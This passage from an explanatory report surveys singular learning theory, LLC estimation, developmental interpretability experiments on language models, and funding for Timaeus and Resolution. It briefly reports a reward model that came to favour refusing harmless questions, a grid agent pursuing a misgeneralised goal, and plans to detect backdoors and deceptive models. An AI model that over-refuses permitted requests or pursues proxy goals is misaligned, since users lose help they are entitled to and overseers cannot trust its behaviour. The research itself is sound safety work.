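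Plain SGLD did less well in their tests. At highly degenerate points, its LLC estimates were right on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged. At other step sizes, it consistently underestimated the LLC at these points. A version with RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, though it overestimated the LLC at less degenerate points. When Hitchcock and Hoogland tried both on a small language model, the RMSProp version failed visibly if the step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate with no warning.

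Other mistakes push the estimate in predictable directions. If the step is too small or the run too short, the sampler stays near its starting point and the estimate comes out low. If the step is too large, the sampler becomes unstable, and the estimate comes out high or the numbers overflow. If $w^*$ isn't at a minimum, the sampler may find a lower loss nearby and return a negative complexity, which makes no sense. Raising $\gamma$ keeps the sampler near $w^*$, but too high a $\gamma$ makes it insensitive to the loss landscape. Settings that work for one size of network often fail for another.

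No theorem guarantees that the sampler works on networks of this kind. The standard proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. They describe why the estimator works in practice as an open problem. Deep linear networks are only one kind of singular model, so good results on them don't establish that the estimator is accurate on a transformer.

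For these reasons researchers mostly compare estimates instead of relying on their absolute values. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. A comparison like this can still be valid if the estimator has a constant bias, but not if the bias varies with the network's degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that kind of bias in SGLD.

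### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Some early introductions to SLT gave the impression that it explains why neural networks generalise, or do well on examples outside their training data. Joar Skalse, who had researched that question, disagreed in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). A network can usually fit even randomly labelled images, so it could represent many functions that match its training data but fail on everything else. Training still tends to find functions that generalise, so networks must have some bias towards simple ones. SLT shows that settings with low $\lambda$ come to dominate a Bayesian learner's beliefs, but Skalse objected that nothing in the theory makes those settings correspond to simple functions.

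His example was a model with 15 parameters that produces polynomials up to degree four, in which some coefficients are products of several parameters. He arranged the products so that the model would favour a complicated polynomial over a simple one that fitted the data equally well. Readers found mistakes in the example, which he corrected, but Lau and colleagues later published a cleaner one that makes the same point:

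$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x).$$

Let $f_1$ be a simple function, such as the identity, and $f_2$ a random lookup table. If $f_1$ is the true function, the best setting is $w = 1$, the excess loss is roughly quadratic near it, and $\lambda = 1/2$. If $f_2$ is the true function, the best setting is $w = 0$, the excess loss grows as $w^{16}$, and $\lambda = 1/16$. The lookup table has the lower coefficient, so $\lambda$ measures how hard a function is for a particular model to represent, and a different model could rank the same functions in the opposite order.

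Skalse argued that a Bayesian learner's bias depends on its prior and on its parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting. He thought SLT abstracts away from both, and he preferred to study the map directly. In his view, neural networks generalise because far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of the estimator's inventors, replied that he thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, but he agreed that it had not explained why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. Skalse said this last point was exactly his criticism. Murfet also conceded that some of the popular writing had misled people.

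Other participants argued that low $\lambda$ and simplicity are correlated in neural networks, even if they needn't be in general. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and a network with four is trained on it. The spare neuron gives the second network extra directions in which its parameters can change without affecting the output, which lowers $\lambda$. If the fourth neuron were necessary, those directions would not exist. Hoogland added that the polynomial model has the same symmetries everywhere, while a network gains more at particular parameter values. For example, when two neighbouring straight pieces of a ReLU network's graph line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function. Skalse accepted that the correlation probably holds for neural networks but maintained that it depends on facts about networks that SLT doesn't supply.

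Skalse seems to have been right about generalisation, but this weakens the case for using SLT in interpretability less than one might expect. He and Murfet both thought SLT was promising for studying sudden changes during training. For that purpose, $\lambda$ only has to change when the network's internal structure changes. But a rise in $\lambda$ doesn't prove that the network has learned something more complicated by human standards.

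Skalse also objected that SLT's theorems describe the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* similarly argues that in a model with very many parameters, the formula's error at a realistic amount of data could be enormous, and that the theorems need valleys that are exactly flat. For example, a valley with an excess loss of $w^4 + 0.001w^2$ is only nearly flat. Strictly, its $\lambda$ is $1/2$, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero, but this happens only when the excess loss is below about one in a million. At coarser scales the valley looks like $w^4$, and an estimate would come out near $1/4$.

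Arguably the estimate is more useful than the theoretical value, because it describes the landscape at the scale that the data can resolve. Murfet considers it an empirical question whether the infinite-data limit is relevant, and he said the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small $n$ in a toy network. The wider evidence is mixed. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) measured how $\lambda$ grew with problem difficulty in several families of small models and tested a hypothesis about how quickly networks jump between solutions. Some experiments recovered known scaling laws, and others deviated from the theory.

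### Whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling

Engineers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its relatives, because Bayesian inference would take far too much computation. SGD follows a single path through the possible weights, using small random batches of data to reduce the loss. Watanabe's theorems don't cover this procedure, so they don't show that training will favour a low $\lambda$.

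Skalse, despite his other criticisms, didn't think this was a serious problem, because experiments suggest that the two procedures give similar results. Murfet thought the gap was probably bigger than Skalse believed. The main experimental evidence comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For several standard networks and datasets, it compares the probability that SGD arrives at a given function with the probability a Bayesian learner would assign to that function. The two probabilities correlated strongly, with smaller differences that depended on the training method. This is good evidence about which functions SGD finds, but weaker evidence about $\lambda$, which describes a neighbourhood of parameter settings, because the same function can occur at settings with different values of $\lambda$.

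Attempts to derive the similarity mathematically have relied on conditions that networks don't meet. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample as a Bayesian learner does if the noise in its gradients were constant and equally strong in every direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) keeps the learning rate constant, so SGD bounces around a minimum and its positions approximate the Bayesian distribution. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) points out that such analyses assume bowl-shaped minima, which singular models lack.

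Their own model treats late training as diffusion through a porous material. A network's parameters spread more slowly than they would in open space, and the LLC helps determine how slowly. Under their assumptions, which include large batches, SGD settles into a modified Bayesian distribution that gives more weight to regions SGD can easily reach. So a region could have a very low free energy even though training almost never reaches it.

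Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, offers a reason why noisy training might move towards low $\lambda$ anyway. For example, the loss $x_1^4 x_2^2$ is zero along both axes. Away from the origin, $\lambda$ is $1/2$ on the horizontal axis ($x_2 = 0$) and $1/4$ on the vertical axis. A process that starts on the horizontal axis and takes small noisy steps downhill has a drift towards the vertical axis that gets stronger as it approaches, and it never leaves that axis once it arrives. Larsson's theorems suggest the same pattern for a broad class of losses, but they don't prove that the process converges to the limit he describes. They also assume that the noise is equal in all directions and that the loss is smooth (analytic), which excludes ReLU networks.

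*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) also provides some direct evidence from training, using a small network that has to represent six features in two dimensions. In every transition observed during training, the loss fell and the learning coefficient rose. A Bayesian learner would switch in the same direction as it received more data, but the match is only an analogy because training for longer on the same examples isn't the same as seeing more examples.

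One participant in the debate over Skalse's post thought the differences between SGD and Bayesian learning mattered more than many people realised. He argued that only these differences could explain why networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) sometimes memorise their examples even though a solution that generalises exists. Skalse answered that a Bayesian learner would also memorise some of the time, and asked whether real networks did so more often than the theory predicts, but nobody in the exchange had the figure.

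Much applied work avoids the problem by using Bayesian methods only to measure the network. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes this approach, which takes the settings that a network passes through during training and treats the neighbourhood of each as a separate small Bayesian model. The definition of $\lambda$ as a rate of shrinking volume doesn't assume anything about how the network reached those settings, so an LLC estimate can correctly describe a trained network even if SGD is nothing like Bayesian sampling. Researchers do need to assume that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling when they use the free energy formula to predict which solution training will find, or when it will switch to another.

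## Developmental interpretability experiments on language models

Two 2022 papers led by Anthropic researchers, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and *Toy Models of Superposition*, provided the two motivating examples for developmental interpretability. In both, a network's internal structure changed abruptly during training. Researchers outside Anthropic did the follow-up work described below. Most were at Timaeus, which began in October 2023, or at universities in Melbourne, Oxford, London and Los Angeles, and some have since moved to Resolution.

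### Induction heads and the stages of training

An induction head lets a transformer continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and the model has just read "Mrs" a second time. A head in an early layer has already passed information from each token to the next, so the position of "Dalloway" records that "Mrs" came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to the position whose record matches the current token, finds "Dalloway" and copies it into the prediction. This works for invented names and random strings too, because neither head depends on what the words are. During training, induction heads are absent for a long time and then form fairly quickly.

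*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), by Hoogland and colleagues, tested whether changes like this show up in the local learning coefficient (LLC), the complexity measure from singular learning theory (SLT). Wang and Murfet, who reused the paper's tiny language model in *Patterning* (2026), describe it as a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, trained for 50,000 steps with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and looked for places where the curve changed direction.

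Timaeus reports that the language model went through five stages, and that the LLC could reveal boundaries between stages even when they were not visible in the loss curve. The stages matched particular patterns in the data, such as bigrams (which token tends to follow which) and the repeated sequences that induction heads use. A follow-up study measured a separate LLC for each attention head by varying only that head's parameters. The heads' LLC curves separated as some became induction heads and others learned to match brackets.

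These measurements show when something changed, but researchers needed other tools to find out what it was. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have matched LLC changes to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet predicted a transition before it happened. This is a serious gap because the agenda's founders hoped to catch dangerous capabilities as they form.

### What counts as a phase transition

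The founders made phase transitions their central object of study, and early critics complained that the term was too loose. When Timaeus launched, one reader asked whether anyone had shown that a non-toy network goes through a phase transition, in the physicist's sense, during training. Plenty of loss curves are S-shaped, but a simpler process than a phase transition can produce that shape. If a mechanism has two parts that are useless without each other, each part develops slowly until the other exists.

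The product network from the discussion of SLT shows the effect. If the loss is $(1-ab)^2$, the push on $a$ at each step is proportional to

$$2b(1-ab).$$

The push is about 0.02 when $a$ and $b$ are both 0.01. It grows to 0.75, nearly forty times larger, when both reach 0.5, and shrinks again as $ab$ approaches 1. The induction circuit also has two parts that depend on each other, so the reader thought this was probably why it forms suddenly.

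One of the researchers behind the SLT study of toy models of superposition replied by distinguishing dynamical transitions from Bayesian ones. A dynamical transition is a change in the path that training takes. A Bayesian transition, which the free energy formula describes, occurs when a Bayesian learner switches solutions as data accumulate. The formula connects the two because it implies a Bayesian transition if the later solution has a lower loss and a higher LLC. Researchers can therefore compare LLC estimates from before and after a change. The researcher conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in realistic networks.

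This reply makes the claim testable, but the test is easy to pass, because a network that gradually becomes more accurate and more complex also ends with a lower loss and a higher LLC. The theory also requires both solutions to be at critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, but that is hard to verify in a large network.

The term "phase transition" has also acquired other meanings, so a claim that phase transitions are common in language models could mean several different things. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a phase transition in Pythia-1.4B, an open model released with checkpoints from throughout training. The paper defines phases by how the model's internal states move from layer to layer as it processes text, without using the LLC. Two measures of this movement both jump between training steps 256 and 512.

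In the same review that praised the agenda, Vanessa Kosoy doubted that phase transitions should be central to it. She thought SLT's potential to explain generalisation mattered more, with or without transitions. Another commenter thought the founders had undersold their focus on transitions. The commenter's argument was that a network changes slowly between transitions, so observers can extrapolate and have plenty of warning, whereas transitions matter for safety because extrapolation fails there. This is a good reason to want a detector that works in advance. Much of the research has moved in Kosoy's direction, towards methods that are useful whether or not a change is sudden.

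### Susceptibilities and the clusters in Pythia

The LLC compresses a whole network into one number. Susceptibilities, which Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced in 2025, give much finer detail. A susceptibility measures how one component of a network, usually an attention head, would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the training data. For a component $C$, a context $x$ and a next token $y$, it is

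$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big].$$

Here $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, $L$ is the average loss, and $\phi_C$ is how much the average loss rises when only the parameters of $C$ move away from their trained values. The covariance is over noisy samples of parameters near the trained network, the same kind researchers use to estimate the LLC.

The minus sign is there because giving a token more weight in training makes parameter settings that predict it badly less probable. If those settings also tend to have a high $\phi_C$, the average of $\phi_C$ falls. The covariance therefore predicts the effect of a small change in the data without any retraining.

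In the 3-million-parameter model, each token gets 16 susceptibilities, one per attention head. Nearly 96 per cent of the variation between tokens lies along one direction. The second direction accounts for only 2 per cent, but it separates tokens that continue a repeated pattern from other tokens, and heads in the induction circuit from other heads.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, linked each token to its nearest neighbours, and found 510 clusters of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens. The model's responses depended on how a token was used as well as which token it was. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, while "will", "must",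 "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels and people reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted over 90 per cent of their members.

Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had found in Pythia-70M, and 259 of the 510 clusters had a match. This much agreement between two quite different methods is somewhat reassuring. But the features came from a model five times larger, and the comparison can't show whether the unmatched clusters are discoveries or noise. Clusters of this general kind are also easy to obtain. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier researchers who obtained 1,000 clusters without sampling parameters, by grouping words by their activations in BERT, an older language model.

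The clusters also held together in larger models. In every Pythia model tested, up to 1.4 billion parameters, a measure of how many links lead out of a cluster stayed well below 1, the value for random groups. Yet when the team searched the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. A larger model presumably responds to more patterns, so the method seems to lose resolution as models grow. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling gets harder and distances get noisier with more parameters, or that responses to more patterns blur the clusters together.

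### When a training example matters

Training data attribution asks which examples made a model behave as it does. The classical tool, the influence function, estimates how the finished model would change if one example had counted for more. It assumes an isolated minimum shaped like a bowl, which neural networks don't have, and it ignores when in training the model saw the example. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, replaced it with a Bayesian version that they could compute at any checkpoint:

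$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell_i(w),\ \ell_j(w)\big],$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the losses on two examples. A negative value means that training harder on $i$ helps with $j$.

SLT makes a specific prediction about this quantity. Suppose a Bayesian learner is divided between an old solution with probability $\pi$ and a new one with probability $1-\pi$. The covariance then includes an extra term,

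$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two solutions' average losses on example $i$. If both differences are 2, the term equals 1 when the learner is evenly divided and only 0.19 when it is 95 per cent committed. Influence between two examples should therefore peak during a transition, especially for examples on which the old and new solutions disagree most. It can also change sign.

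Lee and colleagues first confirmed this in a small linear network that learned facts about animals and plants. The network learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, the example "dog" helped it learn about sparrows, since both are animals. Later, while the network was separating mammals from birds, the same example made it worse on sparrows. The team found much the same pattern when they retrained the network with individual examples left out, and leaving out an example had the largest effect when they did it at the peak of that example's influence.

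In Pythia-14M, the influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to grow around step 128, kept growing for roughly 30,000 steps and then declined, in line with an earlier study of when Pythia models form induction circuits. For a closer look, the team trained another 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps. The influence between repeated tokens rose sharply as the induction heads formed, but a standard score for induction heads, computed directly from attention patterns, began to rise slightly earlier. The new measure would therefore have given no extra warning to an observer who already had that score.

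The most practical result came from a 3-million-parameter model. The team quadrupled the weight of tokens in induction patterns for 500 steps and varied the starting step across runs. All runs had the same initial parameters and data order. With no intervention, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form as early as step 5,000. Extra weight near the start of training delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming.

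The same data can therefore help or hinder depending on when it appears in training, and influence measured in the untouched run indicated which would happen. But those measurements came from a completed run of the same model. A company about to train a much larger model for the first time would have no such run, so it would have to rely on smaller models, which would work only if the timing carries over. Lee and colleagues describe their language-model results as "at scale", although the largest model had 14 million parameters.

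### Patterning

Susceptibilities predict how a network's internals respond to a change in the data. Wang and Murfet run the calculation backwards to find the change in the data that should produce a desired change in the internals, a method they call patterning. Let $\mu$ be a list of measurements of the network, such as the average of $\phi_C$ for each head, and let $h$ be the weights on the training data. For small changes, and leaving out a constant factor, $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. Patterning solves this for the data:

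$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest change that should have the desired effect.

They first used patterning to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They gave the tokens most associated with the circuit a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting. With a weight of 0, the induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of 4, they formed sooner and more strongly, and models often had three of them instead of the one typical of ordinary training. The models trained with a weight of 0 were worse at predicting ordinary text, as expected, because such text often contains repetition.

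Computing enough susceptibilities for this experiment took 7.7 billion forward passes (single runs of the model on an input), roughly 500 times the about 15 million needed to train the model. The calculation may not have been necessary, since Lee and colleagues sped up the same circuit with a handwritten rule that picks out repeated pairs of tokens. Wang and Murfet expect the ratio to fall for larger models, because the compute needed for efficient training grows with the square of model size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed set of components grows in proportion to model size.

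The second experiment is more relevant to safety because its two possible solutions look identical in training. Small transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as well formed or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could therefore score perfectly in training by checking the nesting or by just counting, and only its answers on the omitted strings show which method it learned.

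Since both methods have the same training loss, the free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet took models that had learned each method and looked for training strings that affected one LLC much more than the other. The strings that stood out either were well formed except for two extra closing parentheses or had nearly equal counts. They then generated more of each kind and trained 100 new models on each altered dataset.

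When trained on the original data, some models checked nesting and others counted, and on average they classified 31 per cent of the omitted strings correctly. With more of the almost-nested strings in the training data, all 100 models learned to count and the average fell to 0.4 per cent. With more of the almost-equal strings, it rose to 49.7 per cent. A developer could therefore change how a model generalises without adding any example on which the two methods give different answers.

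The results fit the theory behind it less well. Wang and Murfet had designed the almost-equal strings to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead the LLC fell for both solutions, but it fell further for the nesting one, so the difference between them still moved the intended way. The mixture of methods on the original data is also hard to reconcile with the theory. With 200,000 examples and equal losses, an LLC difference of 1 would make a Bayesian learner favour the simpler method by 200,000 to one, if the formula's smaller terms don't matter. Unless the two LLCs were nearly equal, the training procedure didn't favour methods as that learner would.

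### A biased reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applies the method to a problem that AI companies have with reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The reward model learns from pairs of replies in which somebody marked the better one. People tend to pick longer replies, so reward models learn to favour length and formatting, often more strongly than the data warrant.

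The team trained a reward model on 74,508 pairs, starting from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. To measure the bias they used a benchmark called RM-Bench. On its Easy comparisons the correct reply is the longer or more heavily formatted one, on Normal the styles match, and on Hard the wrong reply has the showier style. The patterning target asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard. Each training pair then received the weight

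$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. About 5 per cent of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the better and worse replies. They trained the model again with these weights, using either three targets (one for each level of difficulty) or fifteen (one for each level in each of five subject areas).

| Accuracy (per cent) | Ordinary training | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
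| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench average | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

Using three targets reduced the bias a good deal but didn't improve the model's overall accuracy. The gain on Hard was uneven, at 36 percentage points for chat and 0.3 for code. The team used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither was a fully independent test. Patterning's 14.2-point gain on Hard is about the same as that of SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses SAE features for formatting while the model runs. SteerRM has gained up to 13.2 points without retraining, though on a different reward model.

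In patterning, each weight belongs to a training pair that a person can read, which helped when the three-target version caused a new problem. On harmless questions that a chatbot should answer, accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent, because the reward model had come to favour refusals. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal, since a penalty on length would count against those pairs. They found 2,112 such pairs, and an ablation experiment confirmed that these largely accounted for the drop.

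The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in the 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions without new measurements, and partly worked on a Llama model from Meta. If this holds more widely, a company could do the compute-intensive calculation on a small model and use the result on a large one. This approach would also avoid the shortage of public checkpoints, because patterning here needed only a finished reward model and its training data.

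### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Language models now go through a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, but the original theory doesn't cover it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to this case by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's average reward. The new formula describes a tradeoff between regret and the LLC, and it implies that agents should progress from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

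The team tested this on an agent that looks for cheese on a grid, not on a language model. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. At first the agent moved up or left at random. Then it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. The regret fell and the estimated LLC rose in steps that coincided with these changes.

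The middle phase is a small case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues something that merely tends to go along with the reward. Elliott and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect this, since a simple wrong goal can be favoured over a complicated right one until there is enough data. The LLC has a weakness as a detector of wrong goals, because it rose both when the agent adopted the wrong goal and when the agent corrected it. The researchers told the two changes apart by looking at where the agent went.

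### An outside test at a billion parameters

In early 2025 Timaeus announced that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. It reported that a few hundred samples often gave consistent results even at that scale, and it planned to reach tens of billions of parameters that year. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) list later applications to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to the 9-billion-parameter reward model. They add that nobody working at this scale had checked the measurements against a mechanism established by another method, such as intervening on the network.

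They did so themselves in Pythia-1B, on the task of predicting the correct closing bracket. They first used interventions to find a circuit with five stages. Then they measured the loss landscape around each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs at all 154 checkpoints, and compared the results with how much each component mattered to the task.

Changes in a component's Fisher information, which measures sensitivity to small parameter changes, followed changes in its causal effect, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend that all the components shared, which would make it hard to single out the ones that matter. A count of how many directions the data constrain, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. But it did not track the growth of a component that was already part of the circuit.

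Ji and colleagues also question the sampler that nearly all this research depends on. At this scale, the usual settings move each weight by several times its own size, and the sampled networks no longer make the same predictions as the trained one. Settings strict enough to prevent this keep the samples so close to the trained one that the result reflects only the assumed prior. Estimates from a few hundred samples could then agree with each other and all be wrong. However, Wang and colleagues used the same kind of sampler on the reward model, and retraining moved its behaviour in the direction they had calculated. The estimates can evidently be useful even if they don't measure quite what the theory defines.

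### From measurements to safety

The founders of developmental interpretability hoped, at a minimum, that it would show other researchers when and where to look inside a network. More ambitiously, they hoped to stop or change training before a model became deceptive. The reward model experiment is so far the clearest case of reducing an unwanted behaviour in a large model, but the bias involved was already well known. None of these experiments detected a dangerous capability as it formed.

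Wang and Murfet suggest that a developer might eventually use patterning to require that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data, and then calculate which data would produce such a model. They describe this use as prospective and acknowledge that someone would first have to specify the unwanted structure. They could do this in the parentheses experiment because they had models that used each method. A developer worried about a deceptive model would need examples of deception or some other way to recognise it, and with either could also train a linear probe or filter the data.

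They answer the last point by arguing that a pattern is spread across so many examples that simple filtering may miss much of it or damage something else. The induction experiments don't support this, since a handwritten rule was enough to speed up the circuit, but the reward model experiment does. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the training pairs by length alone, the model overshot, becoming more accurate on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones. It also lost far more accuracy on RewardBench 2 than it did with patterning.

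## Who pays for developmental interpretability

Private donors, and later the British government, paid for most of the work that turned singular learning theory (SLT) into a tool for studying language models. Timaeus, the nonprofit at the centre of that work, lists no AI company among its funders.

### From a six-month project to Timaeus

In mid-2023 Hoogland, Murfet and two colleagues proposed a six-month project to test whether developmental interpretability was viable. They had no other funding yet, and posted the proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Manifund gives some individuals, called regrantors, a budget to award as they see fit. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) names the four who provided the first $143,000 that August: Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Hubinger worked at Anthropic, so an employee of a frontier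 lab helped to pick the project, but the money he awarded was Manifund's. Timaeus listed him as an adviser when it launched in October.

Later that autumn the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, added $455,000, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). In February 2024 Timaeus (2024) reported that it had six staff and enough money to last until October. It was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety research and expected to lose excellent researchers in the long run as a result.

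By mid-2024, Timaeus had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff and had raised $800,000 in total. It asked for another $670,000 to apply its methods to safety problems and received $80,680. In the August 2026 closing update to its *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Hoogland wrote that the team hadn't tried to complete all four projects it had proposed, partly because of the funding shortfall and partly because its priorities had changed. The team never built its planned detector for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), although other researchers later succeeded with a similar project that used the Bayesian influence function. It also never started a project on jailbreaks that work by filling a prompt with many examples.

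Adam Gleave, a donor who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, explained his caution in a comment on the same request. He was impressed by how well Timaeus had carried out its plans, but said he didn't understand SLT well enough to judge whether it would work. He was sceptical of this kind of theory because he had seen others, such as the neural tangent kernel (an approximation that treats very wide networks as much simpler models), explain less than expected. He expected Timaeus to notice if SLT was a dead end and move on. Gleave was friendly to the project, and disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office.

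Timaeus received larger grants in 2025. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) lists two January grants, recommended by Open Philanthropy and totalling $1,557,000, for using SLT to understand how training data and network design determine how models generalise. Manifund puts the funder's total for the year at $3.5 million, in grants of $2 million and $1.5 million. The smaller figure is presumably the two January grants combined. Timaeus had eight staff at the start of 2025, expected to have up to 12 soon, and budgeted about $2.5 million for the year (Timaeus, 2025). Its job advertisements from the period offered $70,000 to $140,000 a year. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also became a funder and research partner.

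Manifund blames slow fundraising in this field on "funder chicken", in which each donor waits for another to pay to save its own money. That may partly explain what happened to Timaeus in 2024, but Gleave's comment suggests a simpler problem, that few donors can assess a research programme built on algebraic geometry.

### Resolution and its $160 million

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and AISI's Alignment Team launched a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution, and Timaeus merged into it. Geoffrey Irving leads it, and its other founders include Murfet, Hoogland and Jacob Pfau from AISI. Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

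Resolution did better than that within weeks, announcing in July a grant from Coefficient Giving of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring success and its need for compute. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. By comparison, the grants to Timaeus described above total about $4.4 million, excluding later money from SFF and AISI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls the $160 million the funder's largest AI safety grant ever.

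It would be a mistake to read this as $160 million for SLT. Resolution's launch post lists five broad areas of interest, and SLT is one of several approaches within one of them, learning theory. The others are:

- scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors
- heuristic arguments, which try to estimate what a model will do, including very rarely, from an understanding of its internals
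- game theory
- the study of "personas", meaning simple patterns that underlie much of a model's behaviour

The grant also includes a small budget for awards to other organisations. Resolution hasn't published a figure for SLT and may not have one, because its research directors will have a lot of autonomy and the final portfolio depends on who they turn out to be.

Manifund credits Timaeus with winning 20 per cent of the grant, or $32 million. It made this estimate to calculate the "return" on its own early donation, and the figure does not show how Resolution will spend the money. Still, SLT probably has far more money than before. Just 10 per cent of the guaranteed part would be $10.8 million, more than four times Timaeus's entire 2025 budget, though the money might have to last several years.

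Money may no longer be the main constraint. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers is now one limit on how much funders can spend, and admits that its own recruiting may worsen the shortage for other new organisations. It also doesn't plan to take on people who need a lot of mentoring, so a researcher who wants to learn SLT from scratch may find fewer openings than they would expect from the size of the grant.

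### The argument for staying outside the companies

The founders considered joining a frontier lab and decided against it, partly because they expect some of their results to be bad news. They are looking for methods that would justify confidence in an AI system before anyone trains it, and also for obstacles that would show alignment to be hard. If they find only obstacles, then, as Resolution puts it, "We might need to yell", which is easier to do from outside a lab.

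They also believe that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Irving described the same worry about narrow strategies and urgent work after leaving AISI. The launch post gives no count of projects to support the claim, and the founders were raising money for an alternative to that research.

Resolution concedes that an AI company would have given it access to models, better security and the chance to see how training is done. It expects some of the most capable models to remain unavailable to the public for long periods. A company might not share such a model with an outside group that hadn't invested heavily in security, and in some cases the decision might not be the company's to make. Resolution hopes that one large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. Resolution pays well above the norm for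 nonprofits and universities, but can't match the equity that frontier labs offer.

The lack of access is a particularly serious disadvantage for developmental interpretability, because companies rarely release training checkpoints. Resolution has ruled out large training runs of its own, so for work that needs checkpoints it will have to use open models such as Pythia or persuade a company to cooperate. Catching a dangerous capability while it forms in a frontier model requires watching that model's training, which for now only its developer can do. Resolution says it wants to collaborate with AI companies where their interests align.

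### Why companies have rarely paid for it

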